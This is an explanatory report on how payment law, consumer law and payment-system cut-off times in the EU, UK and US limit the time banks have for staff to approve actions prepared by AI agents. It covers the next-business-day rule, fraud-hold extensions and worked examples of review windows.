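# How legal deadlines and payment cut-off times limit human approval of AI agent actions in banks

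## Human approval steps and the time a bank has for them

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that plans and carries out a series of steps in other computer systems to reach a goal. Banks have used AI for decades, mostly to score transactions for fraud, while people still started the payments. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, describes a newer kind of software that can start and manage payments itself under delegated authority. In a bank's back office, an agent might repair a faulty payment instruction, decide a customer's complaint about a transfer or assess a loan application.

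A bank can require a staff member to approve each of these actions before it takes effect. Payment law, consumer law and payment system timetables limit the time for this approval. This section covers which agent actions leave enough time for a person to decide first.

This section covers banks' own agents, which work inside the banks' systems. The bank decides whether a person approves what its agent has prepared. Banks treat the agents that customers use to shop and pay differently. *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that four of the largest US banks now block outside agents that use a customer's login.

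### Three things an agent might do

BNY, a large New York bank, uses an AI agent to correct cross-border payments that lack a country code. *The making of a Frontier Firm*, a case study by Microsoft, one of the bank's technology suppliers, describes the agent's single narrow task: read the vendor's address, use a mapping service to determine which country "York" is in, validate the country code, and submit the corrected payment for a human to review. Validations that once took five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds. The case study omits the most important figure here, how long the corrected payment then waits for its reviewer.

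BNY's agent is one of many. The bank had more than 100 "digital employees" by October 2025, some of them working on faulty payments, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). Microsoft puts the count at nearly 140.

Suppose a customer reports a transfer they did not make. The agent collects the login records and payment history, then proposes either refunding the customer or rejecting the claim. In the United States, the bank may also have to return the money while it investigates (provisional credit). Backbase's *AI in banking* advertises agents that gather the evidence, track the deadlines and issue provisional credit where appropriate. Backbase is a software vendor describing its own product, so this illustrates the task but is poor evidence of how much banks let such agents do alone.

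The third case is a declined credit application. BCG's *How Retail Banks Can Put Agentic AI to Work* (2026) recommends a process in which the agent evaluates identity checks, sanctions screening, fraud signals and credit bureau data, then writes a risk summary that states how confident the agent is. The bank's existing models still assess credit risk and affordability. A person reviews the results before the bank approves or declines the application.

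### Review before the action and review after it

Blocking review is a human check that must finish before an action takes effect. Until the reviewer decides, a payment is not sent, a claim stays open or an applicant waits for an answer. Review after execution is a check of all actions, or a sample of them, after they take effect. It causes no delay and can catch an agent that keeps making the same mistake, but it cannot prevent the mistakes it finds.

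People in the industry often say "human in the loop" for either arrangement, and the phrase has no settled meaning. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members from banks and technology firms discussed how to interpret it as systems become more autonomous, and noted that keeping a human in the loop may come under growing strain as firms adopt agents. The difference between the two arrangements matters for deadlines because only blocking review uses up time before the deadline.

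Banks had a second person check transfers long before AI. They call this dual control, which Baker Boyer, a small US bank, defines for its business customers as two people acting to approve one transfer. It makes theft harder and mistakes rarer. An employee who can both enter and release a wire transfer can send money to an accomplice. When two people are required, such a theft needs both to be dishonest, and a wrong digit gets through only if both overlook it.

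Supervisors have long looked for this control. *Tier II Examination Objectives and Procedures*, archived in 2013, already instructs US bank examiners to check for dual control over funds transfers. *Wire Transfers* (2025), from the US deposit insurer, the FDIC, instructs examiners to check that different staff grant access rights, originate payment orders and approve them. Credit unions with many employees have different people initiate, approve and reconcile a wire, according to *Wire Transfer Internal Controls* (2017) from the NCUA, which supervises US credit unions. Those with limited staff may rely on a board member to approve wires, so approvers were scarce even before software began preparing payments.

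When an agent prepares a payment, it takes over the initiator's job, and the approver may be the only person who looks at the payment. This arguably strengthens the case for a human check. Davidovic and Tourpe point out that a language model can produce different outputs from identical inputs and sometimes produces plausible but false statements. They recommend human approval for high-risk or high-value transactions but warn, citing the Bank of England, that delaying a payment for approval could increase liquidity risk, the risk that a bank or its customer lacks ready money when a payment falls due.

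Practitioners disagree about how much human approval agents need. On a panel reported in Nacha's *How AI is Integrated into Modernized Payment Models* (2026), the consultant Jagdeep Sahota doubted that agents were ready to run without a human in the loop. (Nacha writes the rules for the ACH network, which US banks use to exchange payments in batches.) Sahota feared the publicity from a single misdirected payment or delayed payroll. But human approval can also cause such a delay, if a payroll is still waiting for a reviewer at the cut-off time. In the speech *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, took the opposite view of agents that trade and shop, saying that relying on a human in the loop for all their actions is "unlikely to be realistic". Neither speaker estimated how much time is available for approval.

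US supervisors have not settled the matter either. The OCC, the national bank regulator, has a new AI framework for its examinations, according to PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026). But American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that the April 2026 model risk guidance does not cover AI agents.

### Settlement and finality

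How much a late review can repair depends on how far the payment has progressed. When a customer of Bank A pays a customer of Bank B, Bank A reduces its customer's balance and then owes Bank B the same amount. Settlement is the transfer of money between the banks that pays this debt. The OCC, which regulates US national banks, states in its handbook *Payment Systems* (2021) that settlement irrevocably extinguishes the paying bank's obligation.

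Payments can settle individually, which is called gross settlement, or through net settlement, in which the system adds up what the banks owe each other over a period and they pay only the difference. If Bank A owes Bank B $10 million and Bank B owes Bank A $8 million, one transfer of $2 million from Bank A settles both debts. The method affects the time for review because a bank can usually send a payment in a gross system at any time while the system is open, whereas a payment in a batch has to be ready when the batch closes.

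Finality is the point after which nobody can undo a settlement. In Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large and urgent payments, a payment becomes final as soon as it settles. The FDIC describes settlement there as "immediate, final, and irrevocable". If the agent got the account number wrong, the sending bank can ask for the money back but cannot cancel the transfer.

The choice between the two kinds of review therefore matters more for payments than for the other examples. If a bank wrongly rejects a dispute or declines an application, it can still repair much of the damage through a review after execution. It can reopen the dispute and refund the customer, or reconsider the application, although by then the applicant may have missed out on the house or borrowed elsewhere at a worse rate. After a final payment to a thief, the bank can mostly use the review only to find out what it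 has lost.

### Legal deadlines, system timetables and the bank's own cut-offs

Three different authorities set the time limits on an agent action.

The law sets some of these deadlines. EU and UK rules generally require a payment to reach the payee's bank by the end of the next business day. US law limits how long a bank may take to resolve a disputed transfer or respond to a credit application. Depending on the rule, a bank that misses a legal deadline may owe compensation, have to credit the customer or face action from its supervisor.

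Payment systems open and close at fixed hours, or accept files of payments at several fixed times a day. An instruction that arrives late normally waits for the next window or the next day, whatever the reason for the delay. A supplier may therefore have to wait overnight for its money even if the bank has broken no law.

A bank sets its own cut-offs earlier than the payment system's so that it has time to process what customers send. The FDIC lists time-of-day restrictions on entering instructions among the controls its examiners consider. The OCC has its examiners check whether agreements with customers who deposit scanned cheques cover daily processing deadlines. A bank's own cut-off is the most flexible of the limits because the bank can move it. An earlier cut-off gives reviewers more time but leaves customers less time to send instructions. The cut-off can also have a legal effect,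 because under some rules an order that arrives after it counts as received on the next business day.

A business day is roughly a day on which the bank or payment system is open for the relevant kind of business, though the exact definition varies between laws. It doesn't have to end at midnight, so an order that reaches a bank at 18:00 on a Friday, after the cut-off, may count as received on Monday. A deadline of one business day can therefore allow a few hours of staff time or span a whole weekend, and the people who review agent actions may not be at work for most of it.

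The time a bank has to approve an action depends on the earliest deadline it cannot or will not miss. For a payment, that is often the settlement system's closing time or the bank's own cut-off, well before the legal deadline. Disputes and credit decisions don't depend on a settlement system's closing time, so the legal deadline usually sets the limit.

### How to calculate the review window

The time left for a person follows from a subtraction:

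**Review window = deadline − arrival time − processing time before the review − processing time after the review**

Arrival is the moment the work reaches the bank. Processing before the review includes the agent's work, fraud and sanctions screening, and a check that the customer has enough money. The OCC calls this last check "approval", but the term does not refer to approval by a person. Processing after the review includes formatting the payment for the system and sending it.

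Suppose a payment arrives at 16:00 and must be in the payment system by 17:00. Screening and preparation take 10 minutes, and sending takes five. The reviewer can see the payment from 16:10 and must finish by 16:55, so the review window is 45 minutes. If the decision takes five minutes, the payment can wait up to 40 minutes before the reviewer opens it, and at busy times the queue can be that long.

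A faster agent leaves more time for human approval, because both steps must fit into the same hour before the deadline. At BNY, cutting validation from five or six minutes to under 30 seconds frees about five minutes for each payment, which is a useful but modest gain when the deadline is an hour away.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer approves the payment. If the reviewer finds a wrong account number at 16:50, the agent has to correct the payment, the bank has to screen it again, and somebody has to review the new version. Correcting, screening and sending the payment takes at least 15 minutes even without the second review, so the payment misses the 17:00 cut-off. The reviewer would have to get to the payment much earlier to leave time for a correction. According to Microsoft, reviewers at BNY sent back some of the payment agent's responses, though the bank's staff attributed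 this to the reviewers' old habits, not to errors by the agent.

Whether a person can review a payment in time depends on when it arrives. If it arrives at 09:00, the reviewer has seven hours and 45 minutes. At 16:43, the reviewer has two minutes, perhaps enough to glance at the amount and the payee. At 16:50, the payment is already five minutes late, even if nobody reviews it. A rule that a person must approve every payment above a certain amount does not account for arrival time.

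Some agent actions have no hard deadline. In the same case study, which PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) retells, another BNY agent drafts replies to clients who ask why a transfer has not settled, and a manager reviews each draft before it goes out. A client in Hong Kong who writes at 2 a.m. New York time may have to wait for the manager, but the reply has no payment cut-off to meet.

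Disputes and credit applications fall in between. Their deadlines run for days or weeks, which is long enough for a person to read a file properly if someone opens it in time. But the subtraction has to use the hours that reviewers work. A team that works eight hours a day has 24 working hours in three business days, not 72, and it must divide them among all its open cases.

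## The next-business-day rule for payments in the EU and the UK

When a customer in the EU or the UK orders an electronic payment, the customer's bank generally has until the end of the next business day to get the money to the payee's bank. This deadline is known as D+1, where D is the day the bank receives the order. Any review that holds up the payment has to fit into that period.

The EU rule comes from the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), *Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2015). Member states write its rules into their national law. The UK did so in *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* and kept them, with amendments, after it left the EU. Both texts refer to payment service providers (PSPs) because they also cover payment firms that are not banks. According to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026), the Council of the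 EU adopted its position on a new payment services regulation on 29 October 2026. For now, the PSD2 rules still apply.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises payment firms in the UK. Its guidance, *Payment Services and Electronic Money* (2024), explains how it interprets the UK rules. The guidance does not bind the courts, but the FCA treats a firm that follows it as having complied with the rules. The FCA last updated the guidance in May 2026. The changes listed in Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA updates guidance on its role under the Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2026) concern subjects other than the next-business-day rule, such as how firms protect customers' money.

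The execution rules have no separate provision for orders that an AI agent handles. That could change in the UK, where the FCA and the Treasury plan to consider whether payments by AI agents need new rules, according to Browne Jacobson's *FCA payments regulatory priorities*.

### When the clock starts

Under Article 78 of PSD2, an order's legal time of receipt is normally when the payer's bank receives it. The time limit runs from then, even if no employee or agent has opened the order. If an order arrives at 11:00 and the agent first processes it at 13:00, the bank has already used two hours of the time allowed.

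Under Article 78, receipt also does not depend on whether the order is complete. If an order lacks a country code and the bank's agent adds it, the time the agent spends adding it and the time a reviewer spends checking it both count towards the original deadline.

A payment order that arrives on a day that is not a business day for the payer's bank counts as received on the next business day. PSD2 defines a business day as one on which the relevant bank is open for the business needed to execute the payment. The FCA applies this test to each payment service separately. A bank that processes one kind of payment on Saturdays may therefore have to count Saturday as a business day for those payments, even if its reviewers do not work that day.

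PSD2 lets a bank set a cut-off time, but only "near the end of a business day", and treat payment orders that arrive later as received on the next business day. The UK wording is almost the same, and neither text specifies an hour. The FCA accepts that cut-offs may differ between products, but it expects banks to set them reasonably and tell customers what they are. RCI Bank's *Terms & Conditions* (2021) set a 14:00 cut-off for its UK customers.

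A bank can therefore move its cut-off earlier to gain time for review, but only within limits. Moving it from 17:00 to 16:00 gives the bank an extra business day for orders that arrive between those times. A 10:00 cut-off would do the same for most of the day's orders, but the bank would struggle to argue that 10:00 is near the end of the day.

### An order on a Friday afternoon

A bank that has a 16:00 cut-off and does not process payments at weekends would have the following deadlines over one weekend in January 2027.

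| Order reaches the bank | Counts as received on | Due at the payee's bank by |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 15 January, 15:50 | Friday 15 January | End of Monday 18 January |
| Friday 15 January, 16:30 | Monday 18 January | End of Tuesday 19 January |
| Saturday 16 January, 10:00 | Monday 18 January | End of Tuesday 19 January |
| Monday 18 January, 15:50 | Monday 18 January | End of Tuesday 19 January |

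On Friday, a difference of 40 minutes moves the deadline by one business day. RCI Bank's timetable follows the same pattern with an earlier cut-off. A payment made before 14:00 on Friday arrives on Monday, and one made later on Friday or at the weekend arrives on Tuesday.

Suppose the reviewers work from 09:00 to 17:00 on weekdays and the bank's business day also ends at 17:00. For the 15:50 order, they have 70 minutes on Friday and eight hours on Monday, a total of 9 hours and 10 minutes, although more than 73 hours pass between the order and the deadline. For the 16:30 order, they have 16 hours and 30 minutes of working time. Processing time shortens both review windows.

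D+1 thus leaves at least one full working day for any order, if reviewers work every business day. That is ample for a single payment that takes five minutes to check. The deadline becomes difficult to meet when a payment has to wait behind many others. Weekends make this more likely, because every order that arrives between 16:00 on Friday and 16:00 on Monday is due on Tuesday.

The bank may have less time than the rule allows if it has promised the customer a same-day transfer or uses a system with a fixed closing time, such as CHAPS, the UK system for large and urgent payments. Instant payments in euro have a separate limit of ten seconds.

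The payer's bank meets the D+1 deadline when the money reaches the payee's bank. Under both PSD2 and the UK rules, the payee's bank must then make the money available to the payee immediately, unless it has to carry out certain currency conversions. If an agent sorted incoming payments and held some for routine human approval, staff would therefore have almost no time to review them.

### Future-dated orders and blocked money

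A customer and a bank can agree that a payment will start on a later day. The agreed day then counts as the day of receipt, or the next business day if the bank is closed. If a company submits its payroll on 4 January for payment on Wednesday 20 January, the D+1 period starts on 20 January. The bank has the 16 days before the period starts to review what its agent has prepared.

The same applies if the bank and the customer agree that the payment will start when the customer provides the money, or at the end of a set period. The customer has to agree in each case, so a bank cannot give itself more time by deciding to treat an ordinary order as future-dated. According to the FCA, a bank also cannot use a contract to change when the time limit starts for a future-dated order, even if the customer is a business.

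Early review may be wasted, because the customer can still cancel a future-dated payment until the end of the business day before the agreed day. If the company withdraws its payroll on 19 January and sends a corrected version, the reviewers have to start again with much less time.

In the FCA's view, the next-day clock generally starts when the customer loses access to the money, because neither payer nor payee should be without it for more than one business day. This can happen before the bank debits the account, because banks sometimes "earmark" funds, so that the money stays in the account and may earn interest but the customer cannot spend it. The FCA gives the example of Bacs, a UK system that processes payments in batches over several days. A bank breaks the next-day rule if it earmarks the money when it submits the Bacs file but does not debit the account until the business day before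 the payment arrives. By the same logic, a bank that blocks payroll money on 4 January to give its reviewers more time would start the clock that day. The FCA makes an exception where the bank has guaranteed payment to the payee, as with some card payments.

### Payments with a different deadline

If the customer gives the order on paper, the bank has one more business day. A paper order that arrives before the cut-off on Friday is due by the end of Tuesday. The extra day depends on how the customer gave the order, so a bank appears to keep it even if an agent reads the scanned form in seconds.

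In the EU, D+1 is mandatory for payments in euro, domestic payments in a non-euro member state's currency, and some payments that involve a single conversion between euro and such a currency. For other payments within the EU in member states' currencies, such as a payment in Swedish kronor from Stockholm to Copenhagen, the bank and the customer may agree on a longer period of up to four business days after receipt. Without such an agreement, D+1 applies. Member states may set shorter limits for domestic payments.

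The UK's next-business-day rule is mandatory for sterling payments within the UK and for euro payments through a scheme that covers both the UK and the European Economic Area. For other payments, *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* allow the bank and the customer to agree not to apply it, but a payment wholly within the UK must still arrive within four business days, so an order received on Monday would be due by the end of Friday.

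The FCA illustrates this four-day limit with a payment in Swedish kronor between two UK banks, but the example looks out of date. Under regulation 63 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, as amended after Brexit, the rules on execution time do not apply to payments between UK banks in currencies other than sterling and euro. On that reading, the kronor payment has no statutory deadline.

Many international payments also fall outside D+1. PSD2 does not apply it when only one bank is in the EU, or when two EU banks exchange a payment in a non-EU currency such as dollars. The UK likewise excludes payments with only one bank in the country, apart from euro payments through the shared scheme. If an agent at a bank in Frankfurt repairs a dollar payment to New York and the reviewer takes three days to approve it, the bank does not break D+1, though it may lose the customer or break its contract.

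UK banks may also hold a payment for up to four business days when they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has defrauded the payer. The need for routine approval is not a ground for this delay.

### Which agent actions the rule covers

The next-business-day deadline (D+1) applies to payment orders, which PSD2 defines as instructions from a payer or payee to a payment service provider to execute a payment. An agent that checks, repairs or releases a customer's transfer is handling a payment order, so the time spent on its work and any human review counts towards the deadline.

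Suppose a bank offers business customers an agent that reads their invoices and fills in the payment forms. Until the customer submits a form, nobody has ordered the bank to pay, so the bank can have a person check the draft without using any of the legal period, although the customer still has to wait. Once the customer submits the order, the legal period runs even if the bank's system lists the payment as "draft" or "pending approval".

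D+1 also does not cover payments that banks make to each other for their own account, such as Bank A repaying a loan from Bank B, because PSD2 excludes them entirely. When a bank pays its own electricity bill, no customer has ordered the payment, so there seems to be no time of receipt to count from. But if it pays from an account at another bank, it is that bank's customer, and that bank has to meet the deadline.

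An agent that decides disputes is subject to a different rule. Under regulation 76 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, a UK bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after the day it becomes aware of the payment. The deadline does not apply if the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities in writing. A reviewer has about as long as under D+1, but the decision can be much harder because the reviewer has to judge whether the customer authorised the payment.

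### Refusing an order

Under Article 79 of PSD2, a bank that refuses a payment order must tell the customer, give its reasons if possible, and explain how to correct any factual mistake that led to the refusal. It may withhold this information only where the law forbids disclosure, for example because disclosure would alert a suspected money launderer.

The bank must send the notice at the earliest opportunity, and no later than the deadline for the payment itself. If a reviewer rejects the Friday 15:50 order at 10:00 on Monday, the bank should not wait until the evening to tell the customer. If nobody opens the order until late Monday afternoon, the bank has to either complete the payment or validly refuse it before the day ends.

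A refused order counts as never received for the purposes of D+1 and liability for lateness. If the customer corrects the mistake and submits a new order, the new order has its own time of receipt. If an agent repairs the order instead, the customer doesn't have to resubmit it, but the bank must still meet the original deadline.

An order that sits unopened in a review queue gets no such treatment. The bank has received it, has not decided to refuse it and has told the customer nothing, so the deadline still applies. Under both laws, a payer generally cannot cancel an ordinary order after the bank has received it unless the bank agrees, so a customer who gives up waiting and pays by another route could pay twice.

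A bank cannot clear its review queue by refusing every order in it shortly before the deadline. If an authorised order meets all the conditions in the customer's contract, the bank must execute it unless another law prevents this, so a shortage of reviewers does not justify refusal. A bank might write its own approval into the contract as a condition, but the FCA says customers should be able to rely on proper execution unless the bank has a contractual or statutory ground for refusal. A term that let the bank refuse whenever it had not finished its checks would remove most of that protection.

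The FCA accepts that a bank may need to refuse an order in exceptional circumstances, when it cannot pay on time despite all its efforts. The contract must allow for this, and the FCA would not expect the bank to charge for the refusal. The FCA says this when discussing payments to banks that the usual payment systems cannot reach. An approval queue that grows every month on payday is a weaker reason to refuse, because the bank could have planned for it.

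### What a late payment costs the bank

The payer's bank is liable to the payer for executing the order correctly, unless it can prove that the payee's bank received the money on time. It therefore needs records of when each order arrived and when the money reached the payee's bank.

The first legal remedy for a late payment is to correct its value date, the date from which a bank calculates interest on money in an account. If the payer's bank asks, the payee's bank must treat the money as if it had arrived on time. For example, if €500,000 arrives on Tuesday instead of Monday and the payee's account earns 3% a year, the correction gives the payee one more day of interest, about €41.

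The payer's bank must also cover any charges and interest that its customer has to pay because of the delay. If the €500,000 was due on a debt with default interest of 8% a year, a one-day delay adds about €110 in interest. Compensation for any further loss is less certain, because PSD2 leaves it to the law that governs the contract between the bank and its customer. A buyer who lost a house because the money came a day late would have to claim under that law, and the claim could be far larger.

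A payment that never goes out, or goes to the wrong place, can cost the bank much more than a late one, because the bank must refund the customer without undue delay and restore the account to its earlier state. Neither law sets a time after which a late order still waiting for review counts as not executed, so a bank that has already debited the customer cannot be sure when it will owe a refund.

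Liability for a wrong account number depends on who made the mistake. If the customer gave the wrong number, the payment legally counts as correctly executed, and the bank only has to make reasonable efforts to recover the money. If the bank's AI agent changed a correct number, the bank has not followed the order and may have to refund the full €500,000. Human review therefore protects the bank most when the agent has altered the customer's instructions.

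A reviewer who doubts a repair just before the deadline should probably hold the payment overnight, because holding it may cost the bank about €110 in interest, while releasing it to a stranger may cost €500,000. Paying late still breaks the law, however, and a bank that did so often could face action from its supervisor.

A bank has a defence if abnormal and unforeseeable circumstances beyond its control made the delay unavoidable. A review backlog will rarely qualify, because the bank decides how many reviewers it employs and can usually predict its busy days. The bank also has a defence if another legal obligation, such as sanctions law, caused the delay. In the UK, regulation 98 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* requires banks to have suitable controls for operational risk, but it does not require a person to approve every payment. A bank could argue that human approval is part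 of this duty, but with enough staff it can usually have a person approve every payment within D+1.

A UK bank and its customer can agree by contract that the rules on liability for late payment, including charges and interest, do not apply, unless the customer is a consumer, a very small business or a charity. They cannot use this opt-out to remove the D+1 deadline.

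## When the law lets a bank hold a payment for longer

One business day may be too short for a bank to find out whether a customer is being defrauded. A customer who thinks they are paying a builder may be paying a thief who copied the builder's invoice, and the bank may have to speak to the customer and the other bank before it can tell. UK law therefore gives banks more time for some suspicious payments. The EU has agreed its own rules for such payments, and the US ACH network has an exemption for the receiving bank. A bank that has fallen behind in reviewing its agent's payments might hope to use one of these rules to catch up.

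### The UK's four-business-day limit

The extension became part of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* on 30 October 2024, as paragraphs (2A) to (2D) of regulation 86. It targets authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. A requirement for payment firms to reimburse victims of this fraud took effect earlier that month. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains that the government introduced the extension to support that requirement.

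A bank may delay a payment under these paragraphs if all of the following are true:

1. The payment is in sterling and wholly within the UK, and the payer authorised it and started it.
2. The bank has reasonable grounds to suspect that the payer placed the order after fraud or dishonesty by someone else.
3. The bank establishes those grounds by the end of the business day after receipt (D+1).
4. The bank needs the time to contact the payer or another relevant party, so that it can decide whether to make the payment.
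5. By the end of D+1, the bank tells the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything the payer has to do.
6. The delay lasts no longer than those enquiries require, and ends by the end of the fourth business day after receipt.

The four days run from when the bank receives the order, even if it becomes suspicious later. An order received on Friday 15 January 2027 would normally be due by the end of Monday 18 January. The extension moves that deadline to the end of Thursday 21 January at the latest. This gives reviewers who work eight hours a day at most 24 more working hours.

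The extension does not cover direct debits, card payments that a shop initiates, or payments in euro. It also does not cover a transfer that a thief orders with a stolen password, because the customer has not authorised it.

The amending law, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Regulation 2 Amendment of the Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2024), lets business customers contract out of the extension if they can contract out of the liability rules for late payment. A company that cares most about paying its suppliers on time might want this. The bank would then have to pay or refuse by D+1, however suspicious the payment looked.

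To use the extension, the bank must suspect a person of fraud or dishonesty. Suppose a business customer submits a payment form that the bank's agent filled in from an invoice, and the account number is wrong. The bank can use the extension if a fraudster altered the invoice, but not if the agent misread a genuine one, even if the bank's reviewer is certain that the number is wrong.

A bank that suspects its own customer cannot use the extension either. It has to follow money laundering law, which lets it ask the National Crime Agency for a defence before it deals with money that may come from crime.

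### What counts as reasonable grounds

The FCA considers reasonable grounds to be more than speculation but less than knowledge, and says they need "an objective factual foundation". An unusual payment does not meet this standard on its own, because people with regular habits occasionally make odd payments and many customers have no regular pattern. It does give the bank a reason to look further, and someone may then have to judge whether the payment is suspicious.

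A retired customer who normally pays only household bills might send £20,000 to a new payee. The amount and the payee are unusual, but the customer may be buying a car. The bank has firmer grounds to hold the payment if the receiving account appears in a fraud database, or if the customer mentions a caller who told them to move their savings to a "safe account".

The draft guidance contained a list of risk factors and types of fraud. Most respondents who commented on the list wanted the FCA to change or drop it. They argued it would go out of date as fraud changed and would push banks to delay any payment that matched an item on it. Others wanted to keep the list because they feared delays to legitimate payments. The FCA removed the list and told banks to consider the circumstances of each payment alongside their wider assessment of fraud risk. This gives banks more discretion, but a reviewer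 who has to decide before the end of D+1 has less guidance.

### Enquiries, notice and cost

A bank can use the extra days only for enquiries to the payer or to relevant third parties, such as the payee's bank or the police. According to the FCA, the bank must make the payment as soon as it is satisfied by those enquiries, and may not have a policy of waiting until the fourth day. If the bank holds a suspicious payment until Wednesday because nobody is free to phone the customer, the delay is probably longer than necessary, even though the fourth day has not passed.

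The extension also creates work for the bank's staff. Respondents to the FCA's consultation pointed out that some victims come to trust the fraudster, and that a customer whose bank refuses a payment may make it through another. The FCA confirmed that a bank may try to talk the customer out of paying, and expects that a bank will probably need staff whom customers can reach by telephone or in a branch. Some respondents already considered the four days tight, particularly for small firms.

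In its notice, the bank must give the payer enough information to understand the risk, including its grounds for suspicion, unless the law forbids disclosure. Software could send this notice without human involvement, but a standard message that the bank "is still checking" would not be enough, because it gives no reason to suspect this particular payment.

The FCA thinks the money should stay in the customer's account and keep earning interest during the delay, although the customer cannot spend it. As with an ordinary late payment, the bank must cover any charges and interest the delay causes the customer, even if it never makes the payment. If £500,000 was due on Monday on a debt with default interest of 8% a year, and the bank pays on Thursday, the interest comes to about £329. The bank does not have to cover wider losses under this rule, such as the lost profit on an investment the customer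 was too late to make.

The bank has to pay or refuse by the end of the fourth business day, and it must tell the customer about a refusal by then. Some firms asked the FCA what to do if they were still suspicious at that point but had learned nothing more. The FCA replied that a delay does not change the terms on which a bank can refuse a payment.

A bank could misuse the extension to cover a backlog, so it matters how often banks use it. The FCA expects banks to record the grounds, length, value and outcome of each delay, and the total number and value of delayed payments. It planned to collect data through normal supervision at first and then consult on permanent monitoring. Supervisors could use such records to spot possible misuse, for example if a bank reported many more suspicions every payday and nearly all of them proved unfounded.

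### Incoming payments in the UK

Only the payer's bank can use the four-day extension. The payee's bank must still make incoming money available immediately, but it is not liable for a delay that another law forces on it. The FCA considers that this exception, known as force majeure, applies when releasing the money would break UK laws on money laundering or terrorist financing.

It also applies when the bank cannot yet tell whether releasing the money would break those laws, provided that the reason is outside its control. The nominated officer, the employee responsible for assessing suspicions of money laundering, has to decide. The officer might, for example, be waiting for information from the payee, the payer's bank or the police.

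An officer with 300 unread alerts cannot yet assess the payments behind them, but the bank can control that kind of backlog. A bank whose agent sorts incoming payments therefore cannot hold them all until a person has looked at each one. The FCA sets no maximum number of days for a justified delay, but it expects the bank to finish its assessment as quickly as practicable and then credit the money as of the date it arrived.

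### The EU's new Payment Services Regulation

PSD2 has no equivalent of the UK's four days. The new Payment Services Regulation will contain separate rules for suspicious payments.

The regulation is not yet law. The last round of political negotiations took place on 26 November 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports that Parliament's economic committee approved the agreement by 50 votes to 2 in May 2026. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0.

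In early November, Berryman listed the remaining steps as Parliament's second reading, signature and publication in the EU's Official Journal. Parliament will probably accept the text, since the committee's chair has said she would recommend doing so without amendment. European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026) summarises Parliament's late-November session and mentions votes on the budget and other laws, but not on this one. This is weak evidence that Parliament had not yet voted on it.

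Huertas, Schwerdtfeger and Schmidt write in *The PSR and PSD3 move forward* that the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force. If it entered into force in January 2027, banks would have until October 2028 to prepare.

The UK extension is optional for banks, but the EU will require the payer's bank to suspend a payment when it has "objectively justified reasons" to suspect fraud, under the agreed text that the Council of the European Union circulated in April 2026. As in the UK, an unusual payment is not suspicious for that reason alone. The bank also may not rely only on verification of payee, which checks whether the name the payer gave matches the account.

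The bank must tell the customer without undue delay what information it needs, and make all reasonable efforts to contact them within the D+1 period. If it has not obtained the information by then, it must decide based on its transaction monitoring and whatever else it knows. It must also give notice of any refusal within the same period.

A suspension probably cannot last beyond D+1, because the bank has to seek the customer's answer within D+1 and decide without it if none arrives. The wording leaves some doubt, since the duty to suspend applies "notwithstanding" the next-day deadline, which could mean that a suspended payment may arrive later. If the bank gets no extra days, a reviewer in Paris would have until Monday evening for a suspicious order received on Friday, while a reviewer in London could have until Thursday.

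In the EU, anti-money-laundering law can still justify a longer delay. The new regulation makes the next-day deadline subject to that law, and the regulation's introduction treats fraud as a crime that can require a bank to report a suspicious transaction and refrain from carrying it out. The bank would again need grounds to suspect the payment.

The payee's bank will also be allowed to return money instead of crediting the payee if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud, and it will have to do so if the reasons are "clear and incontrovertible". It will have to decide by the deadline for releasing the money, which is normally immediately after the money arrives.

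### Suspicious credits in the US ACH network

Nacha's rules for the ACH network set times by which the bank receiving a credit (the RDFI) must make it available to its customer. The RDFI is exempt from those times for any credit it reasonably suspects is unauthorised.

Since 1 October 2024, the exemption has also covered credits that the RDFI suspects somebody obtained under false pretences, for example by posing as a supplier with a new bank account. An RDFI that uses the exemption must promptly notify the ODFI, which can then ask its customer whether the payment is genuine.

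Nacha explains that an RDFI cannot use the exemption to delay a credit just because it has not yet monitored the credit, but can if its fraud detection has flagged it. The exemption lifts only Nacha's own time limits. Regulation CC, a federal rule on access to deposited money, still applies and generally requires banks to make electronic payments available by the next business day.

### A payment nobody has opened by the deadline

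All these rules depend on what a bank suspects or knows about a particular payment. Suppose an agent in a UK bank repairs a payment order received on Friday at 15:50. By the end of Monday, nobody has opened it and no system has flagged it. The bank has no grounds to suspect fraud, so it cannot use the extension and must either release the payment unreviewed or miss the deadline.

A reviewer who opens the order on Tuesday morning and sees signs of a scam is too late to start a four-day delay, because the bank had to establish its grounds by Monday. The bank still does not have to send the money. It may be able to refuse under its contract, and money laundering law may forbid the payment. But notice of an ordinary refusal was also due on Monday, so the bank has probably missed a deadline whatever it does.

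Suppose the bank's fraud detection system flags the order at 11:00 on Monday, but still nobody opens it. *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* require the bank to have "established" reasonable grounds, without specifying that a person must establish them. The FCA tells banks to take account of assessments by their fraud detection technology, which suggests an automated flag can count. But it also says that deciding whether an unusual payment is suspicious may require judgement.

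Whether a flag is enough by itself probably depends on what it contains. A flag recording that the receiving account appears in a fraud database gives the bank a fact about this payment, but a flag recording only that the amount is unusually large does not. A risk score of 0.93 is harder to classify. The model may predict fraud very well, but the bank has to give the customer its reasons by the end of Monday and keep a record of its grounds, and the score alone does not help with either.

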